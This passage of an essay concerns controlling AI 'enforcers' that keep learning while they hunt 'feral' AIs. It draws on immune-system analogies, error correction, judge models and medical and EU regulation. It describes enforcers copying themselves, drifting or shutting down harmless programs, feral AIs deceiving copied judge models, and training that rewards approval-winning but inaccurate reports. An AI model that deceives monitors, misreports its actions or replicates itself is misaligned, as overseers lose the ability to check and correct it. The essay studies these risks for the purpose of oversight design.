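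These mutations don't enter the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, so a child inherits the genes for building an immune system but not the antibodies that a parent's B cells rapidly evolved. An agency could similarly confine selection to one site by letting a hospital start new enforcers from its own best performers, while every other site started from the central version. This would be a looser form of the fourth policy.

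The arrangement can fail within a single body. Lymphomas are cancers of white blood cells, and many begin in B cells. The process that mutates antibody genes sometimes damages genes that control growth, and the damaged cell then multiplies whether or not its antibodies are useful. This trait is self-serving in Boudry and Friederich's sense, and it can arise within one person's lifetime. However, B cells already have the machinery to divide, and the mutation only removes the controls on it. An enforcer that can't start new copies lacks that machinery, so the analogy is closest for a system in which enforcers launch their own replacements.

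In autoimmune disease, B cells make antibodies against the body's own tissue. The body destroys or silences many such cells as they develop, but not all. An enforcer that shut down harmless programs would make a similar mistake. It could do great damage without gaining anything, so checking only for signs of self-preservation would not be enough.

A small part of what an immune system learns does pass between generations, because a mother's antibodies cross the placenta and protect her baby for several months. Occasionally they include antibodies against her own tissue, and the baby develops an autoimmune disease that usually fades as the antibodies disappear. The baby recovers because it received the antibodies without a lasting supply of the cells that make them. This is a reason to share detection rules that expire instead of the enforcer that learned them. The harm from a bad rule would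 then end when the rule expired, because the enforcer that could keep producing more was never shared.

The comparison with B cells fails because enforcers could pass on what they have learned much more easily. A B cell has no ordinary way to write its mutations into an egg or sperm, whereas an enforcer's acquired changes are in files that anyone with access can copy in seconds. Rules and security systems would have to prevent this copying, and the agency would have a strong reason to make exceptions. For example, if one hospital's enforcers caught twice as many feral AIs as the rest, every other hospital would want copies of them.

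*Robot Evolution* proposes a similar barrier for robots that evolve. People would let them reproduce only at a central facility, which could limit how many it built each day, test each new robot before release, and stop reproduction altogether. This is easier to enforce for robots than for software, because robots need a factory. The agency could require every server to run only enforcers whose weights and harness the central office had digitally signed. It would also have to control what the central office trained on, since a local habit can pass into a new model through case reports.

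### Could a stored original keep a learning enforcer stable?

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI as capable as humans would make it feasible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument relies on software being easier to keep unchanged than people or other organisms. An institution can store digital information without errors, keep the original AI systems for reference, and have AI systems check one another for drift.

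Error correction is the most secure of these. If an agency stores three copies of a checkpoint, and each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote produces the wrong value for a given bit about three times in a trillion. The agency can repair damaged copies before more errors build up. Evolution through faulty copying would then be extremely slow, so an enforcer that never learned could remain the same for as long as somebody maintained the files.

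Error correction protects only the original version of an enforcer that has to keep learning. Learning is meant to change the weights, and error correction doesn't distinguish a good lesson from a bad habit, because both are differences from the stored file. If the agency reversed every difference, the enforcer would be frozen again.

The original could instead serve as a judge. Each month, a fresh copy of it would review what the current enforcers had done and flag anything that seemed to violate their mandate. Because the original had learned nothing in the field, it wouldn't share habits the enforcers had picked up there. But after five years of new tricks and new methods for catching them, it might not understand the enforcers' work. It could approve an illegal search or reject a legal one because it didn't recognize the technique.

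Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 5 percent of violations independently, a majority vote misses about 0.7 percent. If all three are copies of one original and overlook the same violations, the majority still misses 5 percent. A feral AI that learned to deceive the original would deceive every copy. Using judges from different developers would reduce this problem, but each would need its own tests and maintenance.

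A more promising approach is to separate the mandate from the skills. A learning component could look for feral AIs and propose searches, while a fixed component checked whether the agency had authority over each computer. The rules about authority change more slowly than feral AIs do, so the fixed component would go out of date more slowly. The fixed component would have to look up the facts itself, because if it relied on the learning component's description of a search, training on closed cases would reward descriptions that won approval, whether or not they were accurate. It could also prevent only the violations its rules covered, so an enforcer could still shut down harmless programs on computers it was authorized to search.

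Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give good reason to think that an agency could preserve an enforcer's original goals and compare later versions with them, but less reason to think that the comparison would catch every harmful change in a system that has to keep learning about new opponents.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

According to the abstract in The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose to control evolving AI by restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they don't favor deception or loss of control. Rana and Singh turn these ideas into requirements that an auditor could check. Besides the five signs that a system could evolve, they call for lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. An agency that found a harmful behavior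 in one enforcer could use these records to trace which others might have inherited it.

They would also make release depend on specific limits. Systems could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and each variant would need a signature that the developer could revoke. Developers would have to log high-risk actions independently and show that the system still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Most of these limits would suit enforcers. They would also require systems to run in a sandbox, which would be harder because an enforcer has to act on other computers.

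Medical regulation already has a procedure for planned changes to AI. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. It can then make those changes without applying again. Under the agency's guidance, manufacturers should state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between sites, which is also the difference between pooling and local learning. A similar plan for enforcers could specify which components may change, how often, and which tests each update must pass, though it couldn't list every trick they would need to learn.

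The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the law. If the system keeps learning after it goes on the market, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Providers of such systems must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. An enforcer that learned from its own case reports would run this risk.

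These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Many enforcers might not count as high-risk. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The rules on continued learning therefore might not cover a bank's or hospital's enforcer, and they certainly wouldn't cover one that an intelligence service used only for national security.
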